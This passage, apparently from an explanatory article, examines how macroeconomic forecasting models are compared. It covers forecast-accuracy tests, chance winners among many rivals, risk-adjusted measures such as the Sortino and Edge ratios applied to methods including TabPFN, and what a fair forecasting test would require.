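where e₁ and ŷ₁ are the error and forecast of the small model, and e₂ and ŷ₂ those of the large one. They then test whether the average is above zero. Suppose the small model's mean squared error is 1, the large one's is 1.02, and the squared difference between their forecasts averages 0.10. The raw gain is −0.02 but the adjusted gain is 0.08, so the large model can pass the test even though it forecast worse.

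The adjusted figure indicates whether the extra variables would help a forecaster who knew their coefficients, but a central bank choosing between two estimated equations needs the raw figure. A paper that gives only the Clark-West test, which uses the adjusted figure, can therefore report a win for a model that nobody should use on its own.

If the extra coefficients are truly zero, the two forecasts become almost identical as the estimation sample grows, and the Diebold-Mariano statistic no longer follows its usual distribution. Carriero and colleagues use the test anyway, citing simulations by Clark and McCracken in which it was somewhat conservative, meaning that it is more likely to miss a real gain than to report a false one.

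### Chance winners and small gains

If a researcher runs independent tests on 20 rivals, none of them truly better than the benchmark, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significantly better at the 5% level. On average, the luckiest of the 20 will be 1.9 standard errors ahead. With 300 forecasts and differences as variable as in the earlier Diebold-Mariano example, that is a relative error of about 0.967, so the best of 20 equally good models would show a gain of roughly 3% by luck. The problem is smaller when rivals make similar forecasts, because they amount to fewer separate attempts.

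Halbert White's "reality check", published in 2000, accounts for a researcher's search across many models. It resamples the test period many times to estimate how far the best model would lead the benchmark if none were truly better, then compares the actual lead with that estimate. The check works only if the researcher includes every model tried, even those left out of the paper.

Even without a search, a 3% gain, which lowers mean squared error by 5.9%, is hard to confirm. With 300 independent forecasts and the same variability, a model that really is this much better would pass a one-sided test at the 5% level only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 640 monthly forecasts, or 53 years. MACROCAST's median gain at twelve months is 0.5%, and a model with that gain would need more than 800 years of monthly forecasts to have even a 50% chance of passing.

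A test needs fewer forecasts when a rival's errors stay close to the benchmark's, because the differences between them vary less. Testing many series also helps. One month ahead, MACROCAST's gain was significant at the 10% level for more than half of the 123 series, whereas chance would produce about 12. Although the series overlap too much to count as 123 separate tests, and Carriero and colleagues do not correct for the number of tests, this result is much stronger evidence than a 3% gain on one series.

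### Treating forecast gains as returns

Central banks may care about how badly a method can fail as well as its average accuracy. Goulet Coulombe therefore treats the switch from a benchmark to a new model as an investment. The return in each period is

rₜ = benchmark's lossₜ − model's lossₜ

where the loss is usually the squared error. If the autoregression misses by 2 and the model by 1, the return is 4 − 1 = 3. The average returns in his tables are shares of the benchmark's mean squared error, so a relative error of 0.90 corresponds to a return of 0.19.

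The Sharpe ratio divides the average return by its standard deviation. If returns are uncorrelated over time, it equals the Diebold-Mariano statistic divided by the square root of the number of forecasts. The Sortino ratio counts only the periods in which the model lost:

Sortino ratio = average of rₜ / √(average of min(rₜ, 0)²)

Suppose one model has returns of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and −0.1, and another has 0.8, 0.8, −0.2 and −0.6. Both average 0.2. The Sortino ratio divides that average by the downside deviation, which is 0.05 for the first model and 0.32 for the second, so their ratios are 4 and 0.63.

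The table gives his results against an AR(4) for US GDP growth one quarter ahead, from the second quarter of 2007 to the end of 2019.

| Method | Relative error | Average return | Sortino ratio | Diebold-Mariano statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.84 | 0.29 | 2.85 | 1.41 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 0.90 | 0.19 | 1.80 | 1.56 |
| TabPFN | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
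| LGB+, competition version | 0.91 | 0.17 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.21 | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| Ridge regression | 0.91 | 0.17 | 1.01 | 1.48 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 1.04 |

The neural network had a higher average return than the professional forecasters but a much lower Sortino ratio, because its losing quarters were worse. Goulet Coulombe concludes that the professionals are hard to beat because they rarely fail badly. Kernel ridge regression beat them on both measures here, but it lost to the autoregression two quarters ahead. The professionals had the highest Sortino ratio at both two and four quarters. Their forecasts were less dependable for unemployment, where their error one quarter ahead was 7% larger than the autoregression's.

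The winner also depends on the loss function. When GDP forecasts are judged by absolute instead of squared errors, a linear method, ridge regression, has the highest Sortino ratio, at 1.25, compared with 0.88 for kernel ridge regression and 0.76 for the professional forecasters.

None of these gains is significant at the 5% level. The largest Diebold-Mariano statistic among the ten rivals tested for GDP is 1.56. If ten independent rivals had no real advantage, the largest statistic would average about 1.54. The Sortino ratios cover only those 51 quarters, and the ranking could easily differ in the next 51.

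The printed ratios also appear to be twice what the formulas give. Multiplying the Sharpe ratios by √51 should roughly reproduce the Diebold-Mariano statistics, but for most methods the result is more than double the statistic. The ratios may have been annualised, as is usual in finance, which would not affect the ranking. More seriously, the ratios mislead when the average return is negative. If two models both average −0.1, with downside deviations of 0.2 and 1, their Sortino ratios are −0.5 and −0.1, so the more erratic model looks better.

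### How often a model is uniquely right

A model that rarely wins overall may be valuable if it is right when all the others are wrong. Goulet Coulombe's Edge Ratio measures this by comparing each model with the best of its competitors in every period. The ratio is the total margin of the model's wins divided by the total margin of its losses, multiplied by the number of competitors.

For GDP one quarter ahead, kernel ridge regression scored only 0.02, so it was steady but almost never the best. The factor model had an average return of about zero but scored 0.85 because it was occasionally far ahead of all the others. The professionals scored 0.08 one quarter ahead and 1.10 four quarters ahead, which suggests that their judgement adds more at the longer horizon.

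The value for a model with no special advantage should be well below the figure of about 1 that Goulet Coulombe gives, because the best model usually beats the second best by much less than it beats the average loser. If ten equally good models have independent losses spread evenly over the same range, the ratio of these expected margins is only 0.2. The factor model's 0.85 is therefore more impressive than it looks.

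### TabPFN and the short samples after the pandemic

TabPFN is a transformer for tables of data, here with one row for each past quarter. Its developers pretrained it on millions of simulated tables, so it could not have learned actual economic outcomes in training.

For unemployment a year ahead, TabPFN was clearly the best method before the pandemic. Its error was 28% below the autoregression's, compared with 15% for the next best method, and it had the highest Sortino ratio (6.1) and Edge Ratio (4.45). A random forest had less than half TabPFN's average return but still had a Sortino ratio of 4.8, because its losses were also small. For GDP, TabPFN's results were uneven. Its error was 10% below the autoregression's one quarter ahead, 1% below at two quarters and 8% below at four. After 2022, its error was 1.02 times the autoregression's one quarter ahead and 0.54 times four quarters ahead,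 but the second figure is low in large part because the autoregression's own forecasts became so much worse.

The period after the pandemic contains only 13 quarters for GDP and unemployment and 17 for inflation and housing. Goulet Coulombe calls the relative errors for these years suggestive, and his own two papers show that they are fragile. For unemployment a year ahead after 2022, TabPFN beats the autoregression in the risk-return paper, with a relative error of 0.77, but loses to it in the LGB+ paper, with 1.08. Each of the other rivals common to both papers has the same figure in both.

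Goulet Coulombe also calculates the ratios across many forecasting problems, treating the percentage reduction in error on each problem as the return. In 20 combinations of US variable, horizon and test period, a neural network he helped design reduced the error by an average of 11.8% and BART reduced it by 10.6%, but both had a Sortino ratio of 1.62. The test period used in half of the combinations contains the one used in the other half, so there are fewer than 20 separate results. On 48,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, adjusting for risk hardly changed the ranking.

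### What a fair test would require

- **Benchmarks:** several autoregressions, with short and long lags and in levels and differences, plus a random walk. The researcher would choose them using only data from before the test.
- **Information:** a linear model with the same predictors as the nonlinear one, so that a gain from more data does not count as a gain from nonlinearity.
- **Data:** the vintage available at each forecast date. A pretrained model would face only outcomes from after its training data ended, unless its developers could retrain it for each date.
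- **Rules:** a list of series, horizons and excluded periods, and the release that counts as the outcome, all fixed in advance. Results with and without 2020 would appear side by side.
- **Reporting:** squared and absolute errors, the benchmark's own error in percentage points, and the gains over time, so that readers can see whether one episode produced the result.
- **Statistics:** every model tried, with a test that allows for the search, and enough series and countries to detect gains of a few per cent.
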